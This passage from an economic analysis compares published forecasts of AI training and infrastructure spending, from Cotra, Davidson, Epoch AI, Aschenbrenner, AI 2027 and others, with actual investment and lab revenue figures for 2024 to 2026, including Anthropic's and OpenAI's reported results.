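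He also set a ceiling of 10 percent of world output on all computing, which leaves about 1 percent for the largest run, or roughly $1.1 trillion today. He reasoned that about 60 percent of output goes to wages, and people might pay a comparable share to run AI that does similar work. He then cut the figure sharply to allow for other costs and for the chance that AI would earn less than workers do. His text gives 30 percent in two places, apparently left over from an earlier draft. In most of his simulations, AI can do all cognitive work before spending reaches the ceiling.

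Davidson based the 22 percent on how fast factories can expand. The chipmaker TSMC's revenue had grown 14 to 29 percent a year, depending on the period, and munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew 20 to 45 percent a year. Building a chip factory takes two to five years. He assumed that chip production, not willingness to pay, would limit growth after the wake-up, so his model cannot show whether the money can be raised. He lists this among its limitations and calls his treatment of investment "hacky".

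Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates the training compute needed for transformative AI from scaling laws instead of biology, and its default inputs extrapolate past trends. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, these defaults give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70 percent chance by 2050, though Epoch's staff don't present this as their own forecast.

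A model that extends the spending trend must also assume when growth will slow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the hardware cost of the largest training cluster in three cases. In the median case, investment follows its historical trend, which Epoch estimates at about threefold growth a year, and reaches $200 billion by 2030. Growth then falls to 20 percent a year because power and chips are scarce. In the low case, disappointing progress holds the largest cluster at $30 billion. In the high case, investors expect trillions in revenue and pay for a $1 trillion cluster by 2030, after which growth falls to 30 percent a year. Epoch lowered its initial figures after calculating that they implied unreasonable electricity demand in 2030. The limits therefore come mainly from power and chip supply, although capital is also scarce in the high case.

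### Investment that the model works out for itself

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates investment instead of taking it from the user, which is what "endogenous" means here. More computing power automates more tasks, automation raises output, and the higher output can pay for more computing power. The model finds the investment path that pays off best, given what people give up today. It includes adjustment costs, which make a fast expansion more expensive than a slow one, but no fixed limit on AI's share of output.

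An imposed ceiling is a guess about how much investors will agree to spend, while GATE's figure is how much they should spend if the model is right about the returns. The two can differ greatly. GATE's optimal investment today, $25 trillion, is almost a quarter of annual world output and close to total annual world investment. It is about 23 times Goldman's estimate of AI investment in 2026.

The result depends on treating the returns as known. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. An investor who was certain that $25 trillion would buy such AI, and who could collect the whole gain, would expect to recover the money in two and a half years. An investor who put the chance at one in ten would expect $1 trillion a year, a 4 percent return, and would do better with ordinary bonds. GATE also doesn't explicitly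 model the lead times that Epoch AI expects to slow investment.

The gap between GATE's $25 trillion and actual spending is therefore weak evidence that investors are making a mistake. Wachter and Wachter inferred from budgets that companies are betting on a 2.7-fold productivity gain, which is large but far smaller than the economy-wide transformation that would justify spending $25 trillion. In *GATE review*, Greenblatt, an outside reviewer, also disagreed with some of the model's design and doubted that changing its settings could make up for it.

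| Model | Starting sum | Growth in spending | Ceiling | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion for the largest run in 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1% of the largest economy's output, for one run | 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | About $4 billion for the largest run in 2030 | 2.6-fold a year after the wake-up, later 1.25-fold | 1% of world output for one run, 10% for all computing | 2043 |
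| Epoch AI's median projection, 2025 | About $10 billion for clusters then under construction | About 3-fold a year until 2030, then 1.2-fold | No fixed limit; $200 billion in 2030 | Forecasts numbers of models, not a date |
| GATE, 2025 | $25 trillion, calculated | Calculated, with extra costs for fast growth | None imposed | 2034 |

The dates refer to slightly different milestones, from transformative AI to AI that can do all cognitive work. GATE's date comes from the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), which presents a new model from the team behind AI 2027 and compares it with earlier ones.

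### How the older figures compare with 2025 and 2026

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high as the cost of one training run. Cottier's team estimated that GPT-4's run cost $40 million and projected that a run would cost $1 billion in early 2027, which implies roughly $270 million in mid-2025. Cotra was therefore about a year and a half early. She had already become less confident in her forecast in 2022, when technology shares fell, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* also judged it too high. If she had meant the price of a cluster, her figure would have been far too low, since the hardware in xAI's Colossus had cost over $7 billion by June 2025.

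The forecasters whom Hadshar compared with Cotra instead underestimated training costs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Less than five months after the tournament closed, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had cost more than that. Many participants had multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and some argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years.

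Davidson underestimated how fast the whole market would grow. He put the AI chip market at about $20 billion and cited extrapolations that it would grow 15-fold by 2030, to about $300 billion. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's data center sales alone ran at more than $350 billion a year. He also said he would be surprised if world spending on computing grew more than 1.5-fold a year after the wake-up. AI investment has more than doubled each year on average since 2023, based on Dean's figure of $110 billion for that year and Goldman's $1.1 trillion for 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to Davidson because his rate covers all chips, and factories have switched capacity from other chips to AI.

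Investors also seem to have moved before Davidson's trigger of 6 percent of tasks. He estimates that workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so those tasks would be worth around $3 trillion. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate was about 3.5 percent of that. AI can probably do much more work than customers pay for today, and Davidson did say that impressive demonstrations might lead investors to act earlier. But spending took off while revenue was still a small fraction of the $3 trillion.

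Epoch's 2025 projections are more recent and have held up better, except for the low case. If hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Microsoft's $100 billion Fairwater site, that hardware alone will cost more than double the $30 billion in the low case for 2030. The median case looks achievable. Getting from Colossus's $7 billion in mid-2025 to $200 billion at the start of 2030 takes growth of about 2.1-fold a year, well below the threefold trend the researchers cite.

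### How far the date moves

In the most thorough published test, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model and left the rest unchanged, including her estimate of the threshold.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
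| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the computing needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of enough computing for transformative AI by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

Inputs from the fast end of the superforecasters' range gave a median date of about 2065, and inputs from the slow end gave one after 2100, a difference of about 40 years. Several inputs changed at once, but Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending contributed most to the difference.

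The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, so the size of the delay is surprising. Her model's limit on the total gain from better algorithms partly explains it. Once that gain is used up, only spending and cheaper chips can raise effective compute. A further tenfold increase then takes about nine years at the superforecasters' rates, compared with about four at Cotra's while spending is below her ceiling. Slow spending growth therefore delays timelines most when the threshold is high and progress has to continue for decades. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' inputs are still compatible with short timelines if the threshold is low.

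Spending assumptions were only part of the disagreement between the superforecasters and Cotra. The median superforecaster, asked directly, gave a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. Cotra's model gives about 35 percent with the superforecasters' own inputs, so most of them evidently doubted the model itself.

Davidson found a much smaller effect. His median was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he calculated for Cotra's model with the same thresholds. In his breakdown of a typical case, faster spending growth accounts for about two years of the difference, and AI's contribution to research and economic growth for about six. However, spending rises quickly on both of the paths he compared, while the superforecasters expected it to rise slowly. The threshold was the input that mattered most in his tests. Lowering its median by a factor of 100,000 moved the date from 2043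 to 2034.

The ceiling matters less than the growth rate in these models. By Davidson's account of Cotra's inputs, effective compute still grows about 1.8-fold a year after spending reaches its ceiling. By the delay formula, halving the ceiling would postpone a threshold by about 14 months, and cutting it to a tenth would postpone it by about four years. The full delay would apply only to thresholds that a lab would cross after the mid-2040s. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 and thinks a $100 billion cluster could reach the threshold could adopt Cotra's 1 percent ceiling, about $300 billion today, without changing the date.

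Actual growth has moved the dates more than any of these ceilings would. Davidson's model gave a date of about 2040 when he built it. Updated with the computing power that companies have since acquired, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*. Spending doesn't account for all of that shift of about a decade, since chips have improved too. But if spending stopped growing, the model would have to give a later date. None of these tests includes a year in which spending falls.

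## Forecast and actual spending, 2024 to 2026

Both scenarios put world spending on AI at about $1 trillion in 2027. Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2026 that spending would reach that level in 2026, a year earlier. The scenarios' forecasts were too low, and so were forecasts that banks made much later.

### The totals side by side

Aschenbrenner's table covers only even-numbered years, so his entries for 2025 and 2027 below are geometric midpoints. The 2027 midpoint agrees with his statement in the text that investment could pass $1 trillion that year. The hyperscaler column comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Its 2026 figure must include an estimate for the last months of the year, and the later figures are analysts' consensus. The next column, which adds the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, is a forecast by the research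 firm TrendForce, reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). In the last column, the figures for 2025 and 2030 are from UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* (2025). The $1 trillion for 2026 is Goldman's August estimate. The $1.1 trillion for 2026 and the $1.8 trillion for 2027 are its November forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027*.

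| Year | Aschenbrenner: world AI investment | Dean: world AI data centers | Hyperscalers' total capex | Nine cloud companies' total capex | World AI investment, bank estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | $270 billion | $241 billion | | |
| 2025 | about $270 billion | $400 billion | $416 billion | about $465 billion | $423 billion |
| 2026 | $500 billion | $600 billion | $777 billion | $957 billion | $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion |
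| 2027 | about $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.1 trillion | over $1.5 trillion | $1.8 trillion (November forecast) |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | | $1.2 trillion | | |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | | $1.2 trillion | | $1.3 trillion |

Dean's figures for the early years have proved accurate. Goldman Sachs estimates that cumulative AI investment since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. Subtracting $1 trillion for 2026 leaves about $800 billion for the previous three years, close to Dean's total of $780 billion. But he expected spending to grow only 50 percent in 2026, while TrendForce's nine companies are doubling theirs.

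Aschenbrenner made the opposite mistake. His 2024 figure of $150 billion is a little over half of Dean's $270 billion, but his growth rate of about 1.8-fold a year was close to the actual rate. The same growth from Dean's figure would have given a forecast of $900 billion for 2026.

The forecasts diverge widely after 2027. Aschenbrenner has spending quadruple from $2 trillion in 2028 to $8 trillion in 2030, while the consensus has hyperscalers spending about the same amount every year. Lee and Greenbaum's forecast is in between but much closer to the consensus, with AI investment of $1.2 trillion in 2028 and $1.6 trillion in 2030. If Goldman's November forecast of $1.8 trillion for 2027 alone proves right, spending would need to grow only 11 percent to match Aschenbrenner's 2028 figure.

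### Why the figures don't match

Estimates of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 range from $730 billion to $957 billion and cover different companies. Fitzgerald's $730 billion is the midpoint of combined guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. IEEE ComSoc adds Oracle and gets $777 billion. Morgan Stanley forecasts $957 billion for the same four plus SpaceX, according to TMTPost's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* (2026).

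Much of this capital expenditure isn't for AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division and the rest to things like warehouses and robots. Estimates of spending on AI equipment alone are lower, even though they include every buyer in the world. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) puts the 2025 market for accelerators, storage, networking and security tools at $337 billion. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) gives $318 billion.

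Adding up the companies' capital spending guidance mixes different definitions, partly because they treat finance leases differently. A finance lease is a rental so long that accountants treat it as a purchase. In the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft reported capital expenditure of $34.9 billion, including $11.1 billion of finance leases, but paid only $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while Meta's includes the principal it repays on finance leases.

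The hyperscalers' capital spending totals leave out some data centers. Meta moved its Louisiana site into a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, and Fitzgerald reports that Meta's finance chief said the construction cost would no longer count as capital expenditure. Even the 20 percent that Meta pays appears elsewhere in its accounts.

Microsoft's financial year also starts in July. Its guidance in late 2025 implied more than $140 billion for the year ending in June 2026, and its latest figure for calendar 2026 is $170 billion. When spending grows 87 percent a year, as the hyperscalers' did in 2026, a twelve-month total is more than a third higher if the period starts six months later.

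Finally, some of the money buys no extra computing power. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise more than 90 percent in 2027, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, while shipments grow about 36 percent. The average server would cost about 41 percent more. That overstates inflation because newer servers contain more and faster chips, but TrendForce also attributes the increase to shortages, especially of memory. As some evidence to the contrary, the server maker Dell told regulators that its AI server revenue had doubled over the past year mainly because it sold more machines.

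Some suppliers also demand payment in advance. According to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), the data company FactSet estimated in July that hyperscalers would spend around $800 billion in 2026, including finance leases and prepayments. A deposit paid in 2026 may be for chips that won't be used until 2027.

### One comparison on equal terms

The scenarios' totals and Goldman Sachs's adjusted figure both cover AI spending by every company in the world, so they can be compared. Goldman subtracts the 2022 level of spending because its analysts think nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. It also leaves out leases where it can, because another company may already have counted the same hardware as a purchase.

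| Step | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex, analysts' consensus | $794 billion |
| Minus their capex in 2022 (Vanguard's figure) | −$159 billion |
| Plus AI spending by all other companies, minus leases counted twice | about +$365 billion |
| World AI investment | about $1 trillion |
| Minus higher component prices, about a tenth | −$100 billion |
| World AI investment without the price rise | about $900 billion |

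Goldman doesn't publish the $365 billion figure, which is what remains after the other steps. The result is 1.5 times Dean's forecast and 1.8 times Aschenbrenner's.

The method's weakest step is treating all spending growth since 2022 as AI. Amazon's spending outside its cloud division rose from about $8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to almost $28 billion a year later, and this method counts most of the increase as AI. Goldman checked its total in two other ways, first with the profits of companies that supply the build-out and then with official investment and trade data. Both checks also gave about $1 trillion, so the error is probably small compared with the gap between the forecasts and the outcome.

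Dean seems to have been almost exactly right about spending on AI servers. His chip output multiplied by his hardware price gives $500 billion for 2026 and $900 billion for 2027, while TrendForce's figures are $479 billion and nearly $920 billion. The two measures differ a little, since Dean's price includes networking. Most of the spending he missed was on other things, such as buildings, power equipment and deposits, for which his total left little room. The money above his forecast has therefore probably bought little extra computing power so far.

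### How Wall Street's forecasts rose

Analysts and companies raised their figures for 2026 again and again as the year came closer.

| Date | Source | Figure for 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | $500 billion | World AI investment |
| April 2025 | Dean | $600 billion | World AI data centers |
| November 2025 | UBS | $571 billion, up from $500 billion | World AI capex |
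| December 2025 | IEEE ComSoc | over $600 billion | Five hyperscalers |
| January 2026 | Company guidance | over $640 billion | Four hyperscalers |
| April 2026 | Reuters podcast | over $700 billion | Hyperscalers |
| July 2026 | Company guidance | $720 billion to $745 billion | Four hyperscalers |
| October 2026 | Company guidance | $720 billion to $740 billion | Four hyperscalers |

The January, July and October rows are Fitzgerald's totals, and the April row is from *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026). The October range should be close to the final result, because the four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

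Measured against Goldman's figure of $1 trillion for 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecast was 50 percent too low, UBS's 43 percent and Dean's 40 percent. The errors are similar, but UBS made its forecast two months before the year began, Dean nearly nine months before and Aschenbrenner about a year and a half before. Until November 2025, UBS's forecast for 2026 was the same as the one Aschenbrenner had published in June 2024.

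UBS may define AI spending more narrowly than Goldman does, so growth rates are a fairer test. UBS expected 35 percent growth in 2026, and IEEE ComSoc reported a forecast of 36 percent. Dean's figures imply 50 percent and Aschenbrenner's about 80 percent. The hyperscalers' actual growth was 87 percent by Vanguard's figures. Dean's and Aschenbrenner's scenarios came closer, probably because they extended a trend, while analysts tend to stay close to what companies have announced.

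The companies themselves underestimated their spending. Early in 2025, Amazon planned to spend $100 billion that year and Google $75 billion. By October, they expected to spend $125 billion and about $92 billion. Microsoft is a partial exception in 2026. Its plan fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July, then to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

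Higher prices account for much of the increase during 2026. The four companies' guidance rose by about $85 billion between January and October. Amazon's $20 billion increase and the $25 billion that Microsoft attributed to component prices make up about half of that. This share is rough, partly because Fitzgerald estimated the January figure for Microsoft. Meta also cited component prices when it raised its range in April. Analysts were therefore less wrong about how much computing power companies would buy than about how much they would spend.

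Most forecasts for 2027 are now above the scenarios' $1 trillion. In July, Morgan Stanley expected $1.2 trillion from its five companies, after raising its forecast by 9 percent, partly because AI chips cost about 20 percent more. In November it expected about $1.6 trillion from eight companies, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026). TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 to 60 percent. The companies have given only hints, such as Amazon's plan to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion together.

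Analysts expected growth of about 35 percent and got 87 percent, so their consensus of flat spending after 2027 looks weak, and they may well be underestimating 2028 too. But that doesn't make Aschenbrenner's path likely. A trend that held from $270 billion to $1 trillion could break at $2 trillion for the reasons that worry Epoch AI, such as longer lead times and strain on national output.

### The audit of "Situational Awareness"

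Nathan Delisle checked Aschenbrenner's numbers in June 2025, a year after the essay came out. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), his audit found the overall pace roughly supported. It found that total investment was on track but the largest single cluster was behind.

Delisle took the essay's investment trend to mean roughly $300 billion in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had announced a combined $320 billion or so. Not all of it was for AI, but he judged that other buyers, such as Tesla, ByteDance and xAI, would probably lift the total slightly above the target. This test was generous, since only $240 billion of the $320 billion would have counted if 75 percent went to AI, the share IEEE ComSoc gives. The hyperscalers went on to spend $416 billion that year, which supports his verdict more firmly than his own evidence did.

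The trend implied that the largest cluster would have about 300,000 H100s working on one training run by mid-2025. The largest runs Delisle could verify used 100,000 to 150,000. Meta had planned to own about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024 but had connected only about 100,000 of them. Delisle attributed the shortfall to networking, cooling and power rather than a lack of chips, so it is not evidence that money was short.

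The gap in cluster size has since narrowed, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest sites are on Aschenbrenner's schedule for 2026. Training runs may not be on schedule. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated, with what it described as extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

### What a correct spending forecast shows

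The spending record refutes one objection to both scenarios, that nobody would put a trillion dollars a year into AI this decade. It is much weaker evidence of whether the scenarios' events will happen on time.

AI 2027 offers the clearest test because its spending forecast for 2025 was nearly right and its authors checked its other predictions. They found that computing power was mostly on pace, but overall progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Part of the gap exists because they now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

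The grade depends on how much weight spending gets, because seven of the fifteen graded predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all fifteen equally gives 75 percent of the story's pace, while averaging by category gives the lower figure. The team prefers the lower figure because most of its uncertainty is about how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce.

Aschenbrenner expected the largest jump in investment to come after one company reached $100 billion in yearly AI revenue. Investment exceeded his forecast even though revenue fell short of it. Investors were evidently willing to fund the build-out before seeing the sales he thought they would wait for. This makes the build-out easier to start but leaves it more exposed if the sales don't come.

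The effects of the 2026 spending are also still to come. Morgan Stanley's analysts found that data centers now take about three years to build, so much of the construction spending beyond Dean's forecast can't affect what AI systems do until 2027 at the earliest.

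## What AI earns and who pays for it

AI's earnings are harder to establish than its costs, because only a few sellers publish their AI revenue and some of the published figures include the same dollars.

### What the companies report

The best evidence of what AI earns is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on November 2 as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Auditors have not checked the third-quarter accounts, but a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in such a filing. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

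Reporters get OpenAI's figures from its disclosures to investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost 50 percent more than in the second quarter, and a run rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of September.

The cloud companies disclose less. Microsoft told investors in April 2026 that its AI business had passed a run rate of $37 billion, which probably includes some of what OpenAI pays it. Amazon and Google report total cloud sales, which include ordinary storage and hosting as well as AI. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 percent in the third quarter and Google's rose 103 percent (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

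| Seller | Figure | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Booked revenue |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | End of October 2026 | Run rate |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue reported to investors |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion | End of September 2026 | Run rate |
| Microsoft's AI business | $37 billion | April 2026 | Run rate |
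| Amazon's cloud | $46 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Booked revenue, all services |
| Google's cloud | about $31 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Booked revenue, all services |

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $30 billion three months later. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts its revenue for that quarter at $4.7 billion, which annualizes to $19 billion. The gap has since narrowed. Ehsan calculates that third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $68 billion, against a run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September.

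### The same dollar in several accounts

Suppose a law firm pays a software company $100 for a program that reviews contracts. The software company spends $40 of that on Anthropic's models. Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so about $23 of the $40 goes to a cloud provider. Together, the three sellers report $163 of revenue from the law firm's $100.

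The overlap can be larger when a lab loses money. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public by the writer Ed Zitron, list revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft therefore received about $16 billion from OpenAI, more than OpenAI received from all its customers. Investors supplied the difference, which still appears as revenue in Microsoft's accounts.

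The labs also count revenue from sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer buys $1 of model use through a partner, OpenAI counts only its cut of about 20 cents, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Both methods are legitimate, but the difference makes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI look bigger than it would under a single method.

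### An estimate of what final customers pay

An estimate of final customers' spending on AI should include the labs' sales and other companies' direct sales of AI, but not what the labs pay to rent computing. The first two rows of the table below are third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The low figure for Microsoft is reduced by the amount OpenAI paid the company in 2025.

The estimate for Amazon and Google is rougher. Their combined cloud revenue was about $28 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Growth of 20 percent in their older business would account for about $10 billion of that. Anthropic's quarterly computing bill rose by about $8 billion over the same year, and most of the increase probably went to Amazon and Google. That leaves about $10 billion a quarter, or $40 billion a year.

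| Seller | Yearly sales to customers other than the labs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| Microsoft | $21 billion to $37 billion |
| Amazon's and Google's clouds | about $40 billion |
| Total | about $170 billion to $185 billion |

The last two sellers' figures could easily be wrong by half. The $40 billion is too high in that it still includes rent from OpenAI and smaller developers, but it leaves out AI services the two clouds already sold a year ago. The total also omits Chinese companies and subscriptions to Google's Gemini. A reasonable central guess is about $180 billion a year, with around 60 percent of it coming from two companies.

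### Revenue against the scenarios

Aschenbrenner expected one big technology company to reach a $100 billion run rate from AI around the middle of 2026. Microsoft's was a little over a third of that in April. Anthropic, which is not the kind of company he had in mind, came closest, with $47 billion in late May and about $65 billion in July by Sacra's estimate. If Anthropic keeps growing 14 percent a month, as it did in October, it will pass $100 billion around the end of 2026, about six months later than he expected. At half that pace, it would get there in February 2027.

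AI 2027 projected $45 billion of revenue in 2026 for its leading company. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in nine months and will finish the year at about $53 billion if sales hold October's pace. OpenAI would finish at about $35 billion if its sales held September's pace.

| Forecast | Forecast figure | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, leading company's run rate, mid-2026 | $100 billion | $47 billion to $65 billion (Anthropic) | 35% to 53% below |
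| AI 2027, leading company's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion (OpenAI) | 7% below |
| AI 2027, leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | about $53 billion (Anthropic) | about 19% above |
| The same forecast | $45 billion | about $35 billion (OpenAI) | about 22% below |

Anthropic's lead over the forecast depends partly on its accounting. Dean based his figures on OpenAI's, which include only its share of some sales made through partners. If more than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came through partners, and it had booked only 20 cents of each of those dollars, its total for 2026 would fall below $45 billion. So AI 2027's revenue forecast was about right, and Aschenbrenner's was early by half a year or slightly more.

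He was less accurate about where the money would come from. His example was an add-on for office workers at $100 a month, but subscriptions brought in only 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers who pay by use supplied the other 79 percent. FutureSearch's projection for AI 2027 looks more accurate, since it put agents at two-thirds of revenue by mid-2027. Not all usage-based sales come from agents, but an agent calls a model many times in a single task, and Sacra links the growth in Anthropic's usage to that kind of work.

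### Margins and losses

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mostly computing. Estimates for Anthropic vary widely. Epoch AI uses 40 percent for 2025, based on press reports, and PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44 percent for the second quarter of 2026. After the filing, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* put it at 85 percent.

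The filing makes PitchBook's estimate of a 44 percent margin hard to believe. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times everything it spent on computing and infrastructure, including research. Even if all of that spending had gone to serving customers, it would have taken only 48 percent of revenue and left a margin of 52 percent. A margin of 44 percent would require large costs of some other kind, even if no computing went to research.

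If 85 percent is a gross margin on all sales, serving customers took about a quarter of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, and each dollar spent on serving them brought in nearly $7 of revenue. Dean didn't expect OpenBrain to do that well until 2027. But the 85 percent may leave out costs such as serving free users, so it is weaker support for his assumption than it first appears.

Most of the disagreement about the labs' finances concerns what happens after research is paid for.

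| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Anthropic's operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI's revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss | | −10.1 | −10.9 |

(OpenAI's first quarter follows from its reported growth of 18 percent in the second. Its adjusted losses leave out some costs, so they are smaller than the ones in its formal accounts.)

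Anthropic's computing bill rose 78 percent in the third quarter, far faster than its revenue, and half of it was for short-term contracts the company plans to replace. Revenue per dollar of computing was still higher than in the first quarter. The company's loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The business generated $6.6 billion in cash over nine months, compared with using $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

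Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is a poor measure of how the business is doing. About $94 billion of it is a non-cash charge for the rising value of notes and similar instruments, many of which investors can exchange for shares.

OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Even on the adjusted measure, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.50 in the second. Together, the two labs had revenue of $27 billion, which covered 76 percent of their adjusted costs of about $35 billion. In the scenario, OpenBrain's revenue covers its computing in 2026 with 11 percent to spare. Anthropic has had 43 percent to spare so far this year, and OpenAI will fall well short if it spends the $50 billion on computing that Brockman expected for 2026.

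### Large customers and long contracts

Five customers supplied about 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none supplied more than 10 percent. The top five's share fell to 21 percent in the third quarter from about 29 percent in the first half, as those figures imply. According to Ehsan, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 over twelve months. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, and it may have to give up that revenue.

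Revenue is insecure even with a broad customer base, because most customers pay by use and can switch. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to a rough patch in the quality of its models relative to competitors'. OpenAI's growth accelerated in the same months, after it released new models and cut prices. When a customer moves from one lab to the other, the industry's total revenue doesn't fall, but a cloud company that built for the losing lab may still have to pay for the capacity.

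Cloud providers' order backlogs, the services customers have ordered but not yet received, depend heavily on the labs. In January 2026 Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion and attributed about 45 percent of it to OpenAI. That share is about $280 billion, or seven years of OpenAI's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion with Google's cloud. Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers had reached $900.9 billion by November, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

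At the end of September, Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of future sales under contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses the mismatch between Anthropic's fixed compute commitments and customers who can leave at any time.

After the $70 billion due in the first twelve months, Anthropic must pay another $382 billion by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. If computing still costs 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic needs sales of roughly $200 billion a year over that period, or 2.5 times October's run rate. That is much less growth than the twelvefold rise of the past year, so Anthropic's part of the backlogs looks fairly sound. OpenAI's part depends on investors as well as customers, and some of those investors are also its suppliers.

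### AI inside advertising and search

Companies don't report all of their return on AI as AI revenue. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose which ads and posts people see, and better choices raise what advertisers pay. The two companies sold about $490 billion of advertising in 2025. If AI raised those sales by 5 percent, it added about $25 billion. If it raised them by 10 percent, it added about $50 billion, which is more than OpenAI's yearly revenue at its current pace.

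Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer, and advertising was growing quickly in some years before the AI boom. Some of the spending is also defensive. Google puts AI answers into its search results partly because people might otherwise take their questions to a chatbot. Keeping those users benefits Google's shareholders, but it brings in no new money to buy the next round of chips. A generous allowance of $50 billion would raise the estimate of what AI earns from $180 billion to $230 billion a year.

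### Revenue beside the bill for 2026

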